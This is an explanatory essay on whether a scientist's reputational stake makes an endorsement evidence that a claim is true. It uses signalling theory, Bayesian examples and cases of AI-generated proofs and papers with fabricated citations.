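# Reputational stake and what an endorser's name adds to a scientific claim

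## What a name on a scientific claim can tell a reader

Scientists endorse a claim when they publicly put their names to it, either as its authors or as outside experts who vouch for it. Few people who rely on a scientific result check it themselves. They go partly by the names, knowing that the endorsers would lose credibility if the result turned out to be wrong. That credibility is the endorser's reputational stake. People disagree about whether the stake is evidence that the claim is true, and this matters in practice now that AI systems write long technical papers that hardly anyone can check. Whether an endorser deserves blame for an error is a separate question, because a reader can be right to blame the endorser even if the reader learned nothing from the endorsement.

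Hadari and Koberda (2026) recount in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that in late September 2026 a journal asked one of them, a mathematician, for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he came to suspect that an AI system had generated the whole paper. A note at the bottom disclosed AI help, but only vaguely. It was compatible with the author having had an idea, asked an AI system to develop it and write it up, and then read the result line by line to certify it, but also with the author having read very little of it.

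Most readers are in a worse position than he was. Suppose the paper is several hundred pages long, and a reader from a neighbouring field needs the theorem but cannot follow the proof. The reader knows only that an AI system produced the argument and that a respected mathematician signed it. How much more confident should the signature make the reader that the theorem is true?

For a reader who can't reconstruct a proof, the name on it can be evidence that the theorem is true, in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without being its cause. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal that a proof should displace personal authority, since Euclid's lemma isn't true because Euclid was wise, and anyone with the right training can reconstruct the argument. This seems correct about what makes a theorem true, but it doesn't help a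 reader without that training.

### Four things behind one signature

A signature can carry several kinds of information, and much of the confusion about endorsement comes from running them together.

The signer has a track record, meaning how often their past claims proved correct. This record exists before the signer sees the new paper, and it stays the same if they sign without reading the paper. The signer may also have checked this particular claim, by reading the proof or rerunning the code, and the value of that check depends on how likely it is to catch errors.

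A name can also show what the signer has at stake. Joubert and Riedlinger write in *Integrity under pressure*, a 2026 editorial in the *Journal of Science Communication*, that a published paper "carries each author's name and professional reputation". This stake differs from a track record because it is what the signer could lose now, not what they have done in the past. A doctoral student has almost no record but may have a whole career at risk, while an eminent professor close to retirement may have a long record and little to lose.

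Last, a signature can give the reader someone to question. That person is answerable for the claim, which here means they must explain, defend, correct or withdraw it when somebody challenges it.

A famous scientist who signs a student's AI-written manuscript without reading it gives readers a track record, a reputation at stake and someone to question, but he hasn't checked the work. Something close to this happened at the University of Hong Kong in 2025. A paper on the city's fertility decline listed Paul Yip, a senior professor there, as corresponding author, the one who deals with the journal and with critics. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The lead author, a doctoral student, had used AI for the references without verifying them. Yip said he learned of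 the problem only after the allegations were circulating online, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*. If he did read the manuscript before publication, he didn't notice that about a third of its references appeared not to exist.

The stake was real enough. Yip resigned as associate dean and applied to retract the paper, by the account in The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references*. He also answered for the work, in that he apologised for it publicly. None of this had given the paper's first readers a checked reference list. (Invented references do not show that the findings on fertility were wrong, though they are a poor sign of how carefully anyone had read the rest.)

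A person named on a paper may not have checked the work, or even know they are listed. Dyer (2016), in *Junior doctor is suspended for citing colleagues on falsified research*, reported on a doctor in Oxford who had listed senior colleagues as coauthors without telling them, on papers later retracted for faulty or fabricated data. The colleagues had checked nothing and accepted no risk. An older and more common problem is gift authorship, where researchers add the name of someone who did little of the work. *Gift authorship*, a 1994 editorial in the BMJ, discussed the practice after an inquiry found no evidence to support two papers by a London obstetrician, Malcolm Pearce. The editor of the journal that published both papers was named as a coauthor on one of them. Readers cannot tell such names on the printed page from those of coauthors who went through every line.

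In the opposite case, a claim can be checked so well that the author's name adds almost nothing. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the prime numbers. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (formal verification). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable version, which would have run to some 60,000 pages. The same day, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of AI companies, objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the document or even to understand it.

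A day later the people who develop Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They gave their reasons in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the one in Mathlib.
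- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

All of these tests would have given the same results for an anonymous file. A reader who runs none of them still has to take somebody's word that they were run, so the names that matter now are those of the people who ran them. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests.

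With Alpöge's name on the proof, mathematicians still had someone to ask about it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected them to need some time to digest the proof, and added that "at least we have a human author to communicate with". Tao was describing help with understanding the proof, not a reason to believe it.

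### How far a signature should move belief

The prior probability, written π, is the chance that a claim is true before anyone endorses it. Suppose AI systems have produced 100 long proofs, of which 50 are correct, and a reader cannot tell which. For each proof, π is 50%. A mathematician reads all 100 and signs those in which she finds no fault. She signs 45 of the 50 correct proofs (she wrongly suspects the other five) and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones. Of the 60 proofs she signed, 45 are correct, so her signature raises the reader's probability that a proof is correct from 50% to 75%.

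The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an endorser signs 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the endorsement, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the claim is true.

If she signed 90% of all claims without reading them, the ratio would be 1, and her signature would be no evidence that a claim was true, however distinguished she was. Signing rarely doesn't by itself make a signature more informative. Someone who signs 3% of true claims and 1% of false ones also has a ratio of 3, so their signature is exactly as informative as hers. A signature supports a claim only if the signer refuses false claims more often than true ones.

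The prior matters just as much. Suppose only 10 of the 100 proofs had been correct. With the same care, she would sign 9 of those and 27 of the 90 incorrect ones. Her name would then raise a proof's chance of being right from 10% to 25%, but the proof would still probably be wrong.

I think this is the main reason to be careful with track records.

In the first example, half the claims she reviewed were true, and three quarters of those she signed proved correct. That 75% may not apply to what she signs next, because it depends on how many of the claims she reviews are true. If an AI system starts giving her claims that are much less likely to be true, the same care would make only 25% of her signed claims correct. Even that assumes she catches errors in AI-written proofs as often as she caught them before.

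The two signing rates depend on several quantities. The detection rate (s) is the chance that the endorser's check catches the error in a false claim, which was 70% in the example. The check takes time, money or effort (c), and signing brings a benefit (B), such as credit or a publication. A false claim is later shown to be false with probability q, and the endorser then suffers a reputational loss (L). The expected penalty for endorsing a false claim is qL, so even a loss that would end a career may deter nobody if errors of that kind almost never come to light.

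### What journals require of authors

The most influential rules in medicine on who may be listed as an author come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, and approved the final version. Authors must also agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, meaning they must ensure that questions about its accuracy or integrity are "appropriately investigated and resolved". Because readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement, the committee also advises journals to require written permission from everyone a paper thanks.

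Chatbots do not meet the accountability condition. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, gave the same reason in a position statement, writing that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (COPE, 2023). It added that they are not legal entities and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Most publishers follow this position, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted it in the AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, leaves responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors".

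COPE's rule would exclude an AI system that had never made a mistake and still allow a careless professor to be an author, because the reason for the rule has nothing to do with error rates. Philosophers have questioned the rule on other grounds. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025) grants that an AI system cannot be answerable for a paper but denies that an author has to be.

An author's accountability is limited evidence that a claim is true, because it is a promise about what the author will do once a doubt arises, and an author can make that promise sincerely without having checked much. ICMJE even expects some reliance on others, since authors "should have confidence in the integrity of the contributions of their co-authors". Some mathematicians would ask for more. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) would reserve authorship for people who understand a result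 well enough to explain, defend and correct it. That would exclude people who sign a paper without reading it, but someone can understand an argument quite well and still miss the gap in it.

Editors seem aware of the limits. Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Publishing* that a panel of journal editors agreed named authors stay accountable for AI-assisted work. They also point out that disclosing AI use cannot by itself establish that the work is correct. Two of the panelists make students defend their work in person, but neither treats a good defence as proof that the work is right. The rules require accountability but don't specify how much more likely a claim is to be true when someone accepts accountability for it.

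### Four views, and what they turn on

There are four main views of what an endorser's name adds to a claim. The first is that an endorsement is a costly signal, an act that informs observers because it would bring more harm or less benefit to someone whose claim is bad. On this view, a scientist's willingness to risk a reputation is evidence for the claim. The second, held by critics of the first, is that the risk can separate true claims from false ones only if endorsers can tell them apart, so an endorsement carries no such information when they cannot find the errors. The third is that endorsers who cannot check a claim can still vouch for the method that produced it, as a chemist vouches for an instrument. The fourth, which is closest to the journals' rules, is that a name mainly provides someone who has to answer for the claim.

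These views are partly compatible, and which of them fits a given case depends on facts that people can investigate. Can experts find the errors in AI-generated work? When a claim is wrong, does anyone expose the error, and does the endorser then suffer consequences? Do people check more carefully when their reputation is at risk? How do readers use names when they have little time to check claims themselves?

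## The view that risking a reputation makes an endorsement informative

In *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, Blanchard (2025) presented other category theorists with a norm that the mathematician Emily Riehl had proposed in a talk. Mathematicians would accept an AI-generated text as a proof only if it came with a computer-checkable formal version and a readable account, and human referees had vetted the whole. Authors who write their own proofs don't have to meet these requirements. Matteo Capucci, who took part in the discussion, thought the difference reasonable because human mathematicians have training that others trust and "stake their reputation within a community in their publications". In his view, machines have neither, and they produce too much for people to check every output by hand.

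Capucci didn't explain why a stake should make a proof more likely to be right. One reason is that scientists may decline to sign claims they doubt, so signatures go mostly to claims their signers believe. Another is that scientists who are unsure have a motive to check before they sign. Economists and biologists have worked out in some detail when this kind of reasoning holds.

### Penalties that fall only on false signals

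Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education. In his example, an employer can't tell apart two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5, and it makes neither more productive.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would have 0.5 left after paying for the schooling but gets 1 without it, so he skips it. The more productive worker has 1.25 left, so she studies. This confirms the employer's belief that the better workers are the ones with schooling. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 both kinds would study, and above 2 neither would.

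This works only because schooling is a greater burden for one kind of worker than for the other. If the burden were the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model of job-market signalling because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a name for honest signalling. The cost of schooling makes their signals informative instead. He contrasted them with himself as an author. Readers who expected him to publish many more essays could expect him to describe the current one accurately, since he would want them to believe him next time. Most scientists have the same reason to be accurate, because they also expect to publish again.

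Biologists faced the same problem with animal signals. A peacock's tail takes energy to maintain and attracts predators, and on the best-known account only a fit bird can sustain a large one. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, separates burdens like these, which the sender bears in producing the signal, from penalties that follow only if others find the signal to be false. Some male sparrows, for example, have plumage that signals how well they fight, and other birds harass or exclude a male whose plumage proves misleading. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports a direct test in cooperative fish, which signal with a stripe on the face. Fish whose stripes the researchers had darkened received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with artificially paled stripes also received more, at 1.5 times as much.

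A reputational stake is a penalty of this kind. Signing a paper takes seconds, and scientists whose claims are true lose nothing by it.

Honest endorsers never suffer the reputational penalty, but this doesn't count against the view that risking it makes their endorsements informative. The objection would rest on the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are costly to produce. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that the principle is a mistake that became popular. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit the sender directly, as long as exaggerating would leave the sender worse off. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu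 and Takács, 2022) attributes honesty to "the potential cost of cheating".

Marsili points out that a reputational penalty deters deception only if it outweighs what the sender would gain by deceiving. Anonymous speakers escape the penalty. AI systems do too, because concern for their own standing plays no direct part in what they write, though a company's concern for its standing may affect how it builds them.

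### Sending only the good papers

The closest existing model of this in science is about where authors submit their work. *Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a scientist produces both good and poor papers and knows which are which. She can send each one to a high-ranking journal or to a low-ranking one that accepts everything. The high-ranking journal judges imperfectly, but it accepts good papers more often than poor ones. If it rejects a paper, she sends the paper to the low-ranking journal instead. She loses nothing by trying, so she submits every paper to the high-ranking journal first.

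Now suppose that submitting to the high-ranking journal costs her C, in fees or in time. Let G be the extra value to her of publishing there, and let h and l be the chances that the journal accepts a good paper and a poor one. She sends it only her good papers when

hG > C > lG.

If G is 10, h is 60% and l is 20%, she submits only her good papers when the cost is between 2 and 6. Below 2 she also submits the poor ones, and above 6 she submits nothing. The range narrows as the journal gets worse at telling good papers from poor ones. It disappears if h equals l, because she then has no reason to treat them differently.

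Tiokhin and colleagues conclude, somewhat counterintuitively, that long review times and fussy formatting rules may do some good by discouraging people from submitting poor work. They also find that a journal system could discourage such submissions by penalizing resubmission or by allowing each paper only one submission.

Their discussion of what happens after publication is more relevant to endorsement. If readers scrutinise papers in high-ranking journals, and researchers who publish poor ones then lose citations or have later papers rejected, getting a poor paper accepted is worth less to its author. These penalties could give authors a reason to hold back poor papers even if the journal couldn't tell them from good ones, as long as someone could later.

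All of this assumes that authors know how good their papers are. Tiokhin and colleagues leave unsure authors to future work, but someone deciding whether to sign a long AI-written proof is usually unsure how good it is.

### An endorser who can check

A mathematician deciding whether to endorse such a proof gains the benefit B from signing, whether the proof is right or wrong. If it is wrong, she also expects to lose qL. If she always knew for certain whether a proof was right, and qL was larger than B, she would sign every correct proof and no incorrect one.

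Usually she has only some degree of confidence, p, that the proof is correct. Signing is then worth B − (1 − p)qL, which is positive only if p is above 1 − B/(qL). With B = 1 and an expected penalty qL of 5, she has to be more than 80% sure before she signs, and with an expected penalty of 20, more than 95% sure. A reader who knows her stakes can estimate how confident she must be, but her confidence is informative only if she is a good judge of proofs.

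Suppose that before anyone checks, she and the reader both give the proof a 70% chance of being correct (π = 0.7). Signing without checking would then be worth 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 to her, so she would do better not to sign.

Or she can check first and sign unless she finds an error. Suppose she catches the error in 80% of incorrect proofs (s = 0.8) and never rejects a correct one. Out of 100 proofs like this, she would sign all 70 correct ones and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones. Her average payoff per proof would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.06 × (1 − 5) = 0.46, before subtracting the effort of checking. Of the 76 proofs she signs, 70 are correct, so her endorsement raises the reader's probability from 70% to about 92%. Her own confidence rises by the same amount, which takes her past the 80% she needs.

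She signs every true claim and a fraction 1 − s of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − s), or 5 here. If she rejects a fraction f of the true claims, the ratio becomes (1 − f)/(1 − s). With f = 0.1 and s = 0.7, the ratio is 3, as in the earlier example of 100 AI-written proofs.

Neither formula contains the stake. The stake matters because it affects whether she checks at all. By checking, she avoids signing a fraction s of the false claims, and each of those would have cost her qL − B on balance. With no false alarms, checking is at least as good as signing unchecked when

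c ≤ (1 − π)s(qL − B).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.96. If qL were smaller than B, it would be negative, and even a free check wouldn't be worth making, which is Marsili's point about penalties that are too small. But the endorser can also do nothing, so she checks only if it costs less than 0.46. Between 0.46 and 0.96, checking is better than signing without checking, but doing nothing is better than either.

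Suppose the check costs 0.3. Her best choice then depends on the expected penalty:

| Expected penalty (qL) | Value of signing unchecked | Value of checking first | What she does | Reader's probability if she signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Signs unchecked | 70% |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.16 | Checks, then signs unless she finds an error | 92% |
| 10 | −2.00 | −0.14 | Refuses | No signature |

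The endorser checks the claim when the expected penalty is between 2.25 and about 7.7. Within that range, raising the stake, even doubling it, adds no evidence, because she does the same check and catches the same errors. However, if she can choose how carefully to check, a larger stake may lead her to check more carefully and so add evidence. The evidence comes from the check, and it falls to zero as s approaches zero.

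The example may understate her reason to check. Marsili notes that lies and honest mistakes harm a person's reputation to different degrees. If colleagues would forgive her for missing a subtle gap but not for signing a proof she hadn't read, she loses more by signing without reading than the formula implies.

A bigger problem is that q isn't fixed. It depends on whether readers look for errors, and they may stop looking if they trust the people who sign. Bruner (2024), in *Assertions*, analyses a small case of this. Alf wants a loan to open a bakery, and he always knows whether the market is favourable. Betty will lend only if he believes it is. She can take his word or pay to investigate, and if she catches him lying she pays a little more to punish him. If Alf were always honest, Betty would stop investigating, and then he would do better to lie. In the only stable outcome, he sometimes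 lies and she sometimes investigates.

In one of Bruner's numerical examples, which he calls somewhat extreme, the market is favourable 66% of the time. When Alf says it is favourable, the probability rises to only 66.44%, because he also says so in about 98% of unfavourable cases. If the punishment is harsher, Betty investigates less often and Alf lies exactly as often as before. Bruner strongly suspects that the same holds for people who believe what they say but on poor evidence, which is closer to the position of a scientist who signs a proof without reading it.

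This result depends on Betty having to decide whether investigating is worthwhile. In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, individuals are simply willing to punish anyone who has deceived them, and harsh enough punishment does produce reliable signals. Bruner also finds that Alf becomes almost perfectly honest as the costs of investigating and punishing approach zero.

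Science probably lies somewhere in between. A published proof has many readers, and one who finds an error can tell the others, so nobody has to repeat the investigation. John Baez, another mathematician in the category theorists' discussion, was confident that "important mistakes tend to get caught eventually". If he is right, q is high for the results that matter most. Guilt or shame may also deter scientists. Bruner shows that a speaker who would feel guilty enough about lying is honest even if nobody investigates. Likewise, a mathematician who would be ashamed of signing a proof without reading it has a reason to read it even when q is close to zero.

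### Careless signers and missing signatures

Some endorsers have so little to lose that they can sign whatever they like. Suppose half of all endorsers are in this position and sign every proof, while the other half check as in the example. Together, they sign all correct proofs and 60% of incorrect ones. For a reader who can't tell the two groups apart, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, and a signature raises the probability that a proof is correct from 70% to only 80%. The careless half sign more often, so they supply 57% of the signatures.

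People can also reduce their own stake. Marsili describes operators who run hundreds of fake news sites, so that when readers recognize one as fake, the others keep running. Social media users also limit their stake when they repost a claim and later deny that they endorsed it. A vague note about AI assistance, like the one on the paper that Hadari and Koberda describe, could similarly let a mathematician blame the AI system for an error.

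A defender of the view can accept all this and say that readers should discount the signatures of people with little to lose. But it is hard to know who those people are. The discount should depend on the size of qL relative to B, and seniority is a poor guide to that. An eminent professor with little to lose from an error may gain even less from one more paper. Tiokhin and colleagues also suggest that established scientists may benefit less from publishing in a high-ranking journal. A paper that puts a doctoral student's career at risk may also get them a job. Readers who judge the stakes by a person's eminence will often be wrong, and they may also do some harm. Capucci himself thought that many of science's biases come from the unspoken cues people use to judge each other's work.

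Heavy penalties create a different problem, because they stop people from endorsing claims that are true but risky. Suppose a surprising theorem has a prior probability of 30% and the other numbers stay the same. If the mathematician checks the proof and finds nothing wrong, she is still only 68% sure, and she needs to be more than 80% sure to sign. No result of the check would lead her to sign, so she has no professional reason to do it. Tiokhin and colleagues raise a similar possibility for journals. If sending a poor paper to a high-ranking journal by mistake carried a heavy enough penalty, authors who were unsure of their work might send it all to low-ranking ones.

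Science loses something when this happens, but the endorsements people do give are no less informative. The meaning of a missing endorsement does change. In the example, the mathematician would stay silent whether the surprising theorem was true or false, so her silence is not evidence against it.

The problem is also smaller if surprising claims bring more credit, as they often do. If B were 3 instead of 1, the mathematician would need to be only 40% sure to sign. Checking first would be worth 0.62, before counting the effort of checking, while signing unchecked would still be worth −0.5. She would have good reason to check the theorem and sign if it passed, and her signature would raise its probability from 30% to 68%. The likelihood ratio would still be 5, but about a third of the surprising theorems she signed would be false.

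She could also give qualified support, writing that she had read the proof and found no error but was still uneasy about one lemma. Marsili observes that hedged statements persuade people less than confident ones and put less of the speaker's reputation at risk. If she expects colleagues to hold her to her exact words, she has a reason to claim only as much confidence as she has. A reader would learn more from a sentence about which chapters she had checked than from her name alone.

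## The view that the information is lost when endorsers cannot find errors

Saying which chapters the mathematician had checked would help a reader only if she could have found a mistake in them. This is the main objection to the view that a stake makes endorsements informative. A signal separates true claims from false ones only if the sender can tell them apart. Spence's workers and the authors in Tiokhin and colleagues' model have the knowledge they need, but someone reading several hundred pages of AI-written argument may have no idea whether it is right.

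The penalty would still fall only on people who sign false claims, so the payoffs differ as a costly signal requires. But the mathematician can't use that difference to decide whether to sign, because she can't tell whether the claim is false.

### What happens as the detection rate falls

In the endorsement model, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − s), which is 1 if s is zero. The endorser's gain from checking, (1 − π)s(qL − B), is then also zero, however large the loss L is.

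With the earlier 70% prior (π = 0.7) and benefit from signing of 1 (B = 1), but with s equal to zero, signing is worth 1 − 0.3qL to her. If the expected penalty (qL) is 5, signing is worth −0.5, so she refuses every proof of this kind, including the 70% that are correct. If it is 2, signing is worth 0.4, and she signs them all, including the 30% that are wrong. Either way, a reader who gave a particular proof a 70% chance of being correct should still give it 70%. The reader may learn from the signature that she doesn't expect a large penalty for an error.

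Some people do refuse to vouch for a claim. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes dozens of AI-generated proofs submitted to sites such as the Erdős problems database, a collection of open mathematical problems. Tao thinks many of the proofs are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and several of the submitters have said they aren't qualified to do so. It would be a mistake to count the missing endorsements against those proofs.

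A low detection rate is nearly as bad as a rate of zero. With s = 0.1, the mathematician signs all 70 correct proofs out of 100 and 27 of the 30 incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.11, and her signature raises the reader's confidence that a proof is correct from 70% to 72%. At an expected penalty of 2, checking is better for her than signing unchecked only if she values the effort it takes at no more than 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.03.

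Raising the penalty helps a little, but only up to a point, because a high enough penalty makes the endorser prefer refusing to checking. A check is worth most to her, πsB, when the penalty leaves her indifferent between signing unchecked and refusing, which here means an expected penalty of about 3.3.

| Detection rate (s) | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability if she checks and signs | Most that a check can be worth to her, at any stake |
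|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 82% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 72% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 0 |

If checking lowers her payoff by 0.3, as in the earlier example, no stake will get her to check once s is below about 43%. The information therefore disappears well before s reaches zero. At a detection rate of 40%, a check would still give the reader some information, but nobody with these payoffs would do one.

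These figures assume that she never rejects a correct proof, which is generous. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, note that an AI system can produce a proof that is strange but technically correct. If she rejected 20% of correct proofs because they looked odd and caught only 10% of incorrect ones, the ratio would be 0.89. Her signature would then be slight evidence against a proof, lowering the probability that it is correct from 70% to about 67%.

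### Errors that nobody could have found

So far the loss L has stayed the same while s fell. In practice L would probably fall too, because colleagues who know an error was impossible to find have less reason to think badly of the person who missed it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) formalize this idea in *Reputational cheap talk*. In their model, an expert makes a report, and an evaluator later learns the truth and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The evaluator's opinion doesn't change if skilled and unskilled experts were equally likely to produce that combination of report and outcome.

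Suppose colleagues think the mathematician is equally likely to be a strong checker, who catches 80% of errors, or a weak one, who catches 20%. She signs a proof that turns out to be wrong. A weak checker was four times as likely to miss the error, so the colleagues' confidence that she is strong drops from 50% to 20%. Now suppose the proof was AI-written, and strong checkers catch only 10% of the errors in such proofs while weak ones catch none. Their confidence then drops only to 47%. If neither kind catches any, it stays at 50% and her reputation as a checker doesn't suffer.

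If this forgiveness reduced her expected penalty from 5 to 2, she would go from refusing all the AI-written proofs to signing all of them. Readers would see many more signatures but learn nothing from them. Signing becomes safer as people get worse at finding errors.

This is a prediction about penalties, and it doesn't settle whether she deserves forgiveness. Colleagues might instead be especially hard on anyone who vouched for something they had no means of checking. That would discourage her from signing, but it wouldn't make her signature informative, because colleagues would be objecting to her signing a proof she couldn't check, which she does whether the proof is right or wrong.

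The excuse also covers only errors that are hard to find. Klowden and Tao mention AI-generated arguments that look flawless on the surface but assert something like "all odd numbers are prime". A mathematician who endorsed such an argument could hardly claim that nobody would have noticed the error.

### Being wrong together

An error is easier to excuse when many respected people made it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes ignore their own information and copy each other's investments to protect their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, restated the model and corrected one part of it.

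In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has private information about the investment, which is useful if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. The model also assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. If the two managers disagree, employers suspect that at least one of them is dumb. If both invest and lose money, they may both be smart and have had the same bad luck. The second manager therefore does better to follow the first, even when her own information favors the opposite choice.

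Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding usually doesn't require these shared mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein believed it did. Once the first manager invests, the investment looks more promising to everyone, so a second manager with mildly unfavourable information may still have the best chance of looking right if she invests too.

Mathematicians who rely on the same AI system to check proofs will share its mistakes. If two of them checked independently and each caught 80% of errors, they would both miss only 4%. Their signatures would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 25 and raise a reader's confidence that the proof is correct from 70% to 98%. If they instead both used one AI reviewer that catches 80% of errors, and signed whatever it passed, the ratio would be 5, the same as for one signature, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 92%. Eight more signatures obtained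 in the same way would add nothing, so a reader who assumed that ten signatures meant ten independent checks would be far too confident.

When the AI reviewer misses an error, each signer can say the others missed it too. This only partly fits Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which managers gain from agreeing because agreement is a sign that they are smart. Anyone can run an AI reviewer, so a shared error is weak evidence for or against the signers' ability, and they escape blame without earning credit for agreeing.

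Herding loses information when people ignore what they privately know. Endorsers who cannot detect any errors have no private information to ignore, so herding does more harm when they have a little. For example, a mathematician might have a real but vague doubt about one lemma in a proof that the AI reviewer has passed and three colleagues have signed. She has reason to sign anyway, because she would be alone in a mistaken objection but would share a mistaken endorsement with the others.

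The same motive could delay corrections. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, in *Investment busts, reputation, and the temptation to blend in with the crowd*, argue that managers put off closing failing businesses, and wait longer if an industry-wide shock might let them close alongside more capable managers. An endorser who has come to doubt an AI-checked paper might likewise wait until the AI system fails publicly, when dozens of people would be withdrawing papers at once.

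### Experts who say what will make them look well informed

An expert can have reason to hide what she knows even when there is nobody to copy. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 model, the expert cares only about seeming well informed, and they find that she generally can't credibly pass on everything she knows.

Their simplest example has two possible truths and an expert whose private impression is correct with probability r. Honest reporting is possible only if the prior lies between 1 − r and r. If a proof has a 70% prior probability of being correct, the expert's impression must be right at least 70% of the time for honest reporting to be possible.

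Suppose an expert's impression of a proof is right 60% of the time. If the proof looks wrong to her, there is still a 61% chance that it's correct, so she will probably look better informed if she calls it correct. She also calls it correct if it looks right to her. Her report is therefore uninformative, even though her impression had a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

The loss of information gets worse as AI systems improve. If 95% of a system's proofs are correct, an expert who wants to look well informed will report a bad impression honestly only if her impressions are right at least 95% of the time. An expert who is right 90% of the time could be very useful to readers, since she would spot most of the bad proofs, but she would look better informed if she approved everything.

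The model fits a referee who has to give a verdict better than it fits someone deciding whether to volunteer an endorsement. The expert in the model always makes a prediction, and the evaluator always learns whether it was right. A mathematician who declines to sign usually makes no prediction that could embarrass her.

An endorser's penalty is also lopsided, which can make her signature informative again. Suppose the 60% expert gains 1 from signing and faces an expected penalty of 4 for signing a false claim. She will then sign only if she is more than 75% sure the claim is true. A good impression makes her 78% sure, so she signs, and a bad one leaves her at 61%, so she doesn't. A defender of reputational stakes can fairly say that the risk makes her act on weak information she would otherwise have kept to herself, although her signature still raises the reader's confidence only from 70%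 to 78%.

Less information is lost when experts know their own ability. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, some then always gets through, because the most able experts are confident enough to contradict what everyone expects.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, provides some laboratory evidence for the theory. In the experiment, some participants made reports and others judged how well informed those participants were. As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the answer was more uncertain in advance. The experiment also found two patterns that standard theory does not predict, so the theory's exact thresholds deserve less trust than its general direction.

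### Tao's remark about bad writing

In the 2026 Live Science article *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, but that "AI has broken that signal". He was talking about the quality of the writing, not the meaning of a signature, so his remark does not directly support the argument about endorsement.

Some data support his point about writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. For papers from 2023 on, they compared the complexity of the prose with whether the paper later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Publication is a rough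 measure of quality, and they checked only abstracts for AI use, but they found the same reversal in referees' scores at a machine-learning conference.

Something similar happened to job applications. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the correlation between how well a cover letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52% after a large online labour platform introduced an AI tool for writing the letters. Employers paid more attention to work histories.

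In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) explain this kind of failure with Spence's signaling theory. A signal stops being informative if AI lets people who used to find it hard to produce do so as easily as everyone else. If AI instead halves the effort for both groups, some of the difference between them remains, and the signal is still partly informative.

An endorsement stops working as a signal because the endorser no longer knows anything about the theorem that the reader doesn't. This differs from good writing, which stopped working as a signal because anyone can now produce it. AI hasn't reduced the reputational damage from being caught endorsing a false theorem, except through the excuse described above.

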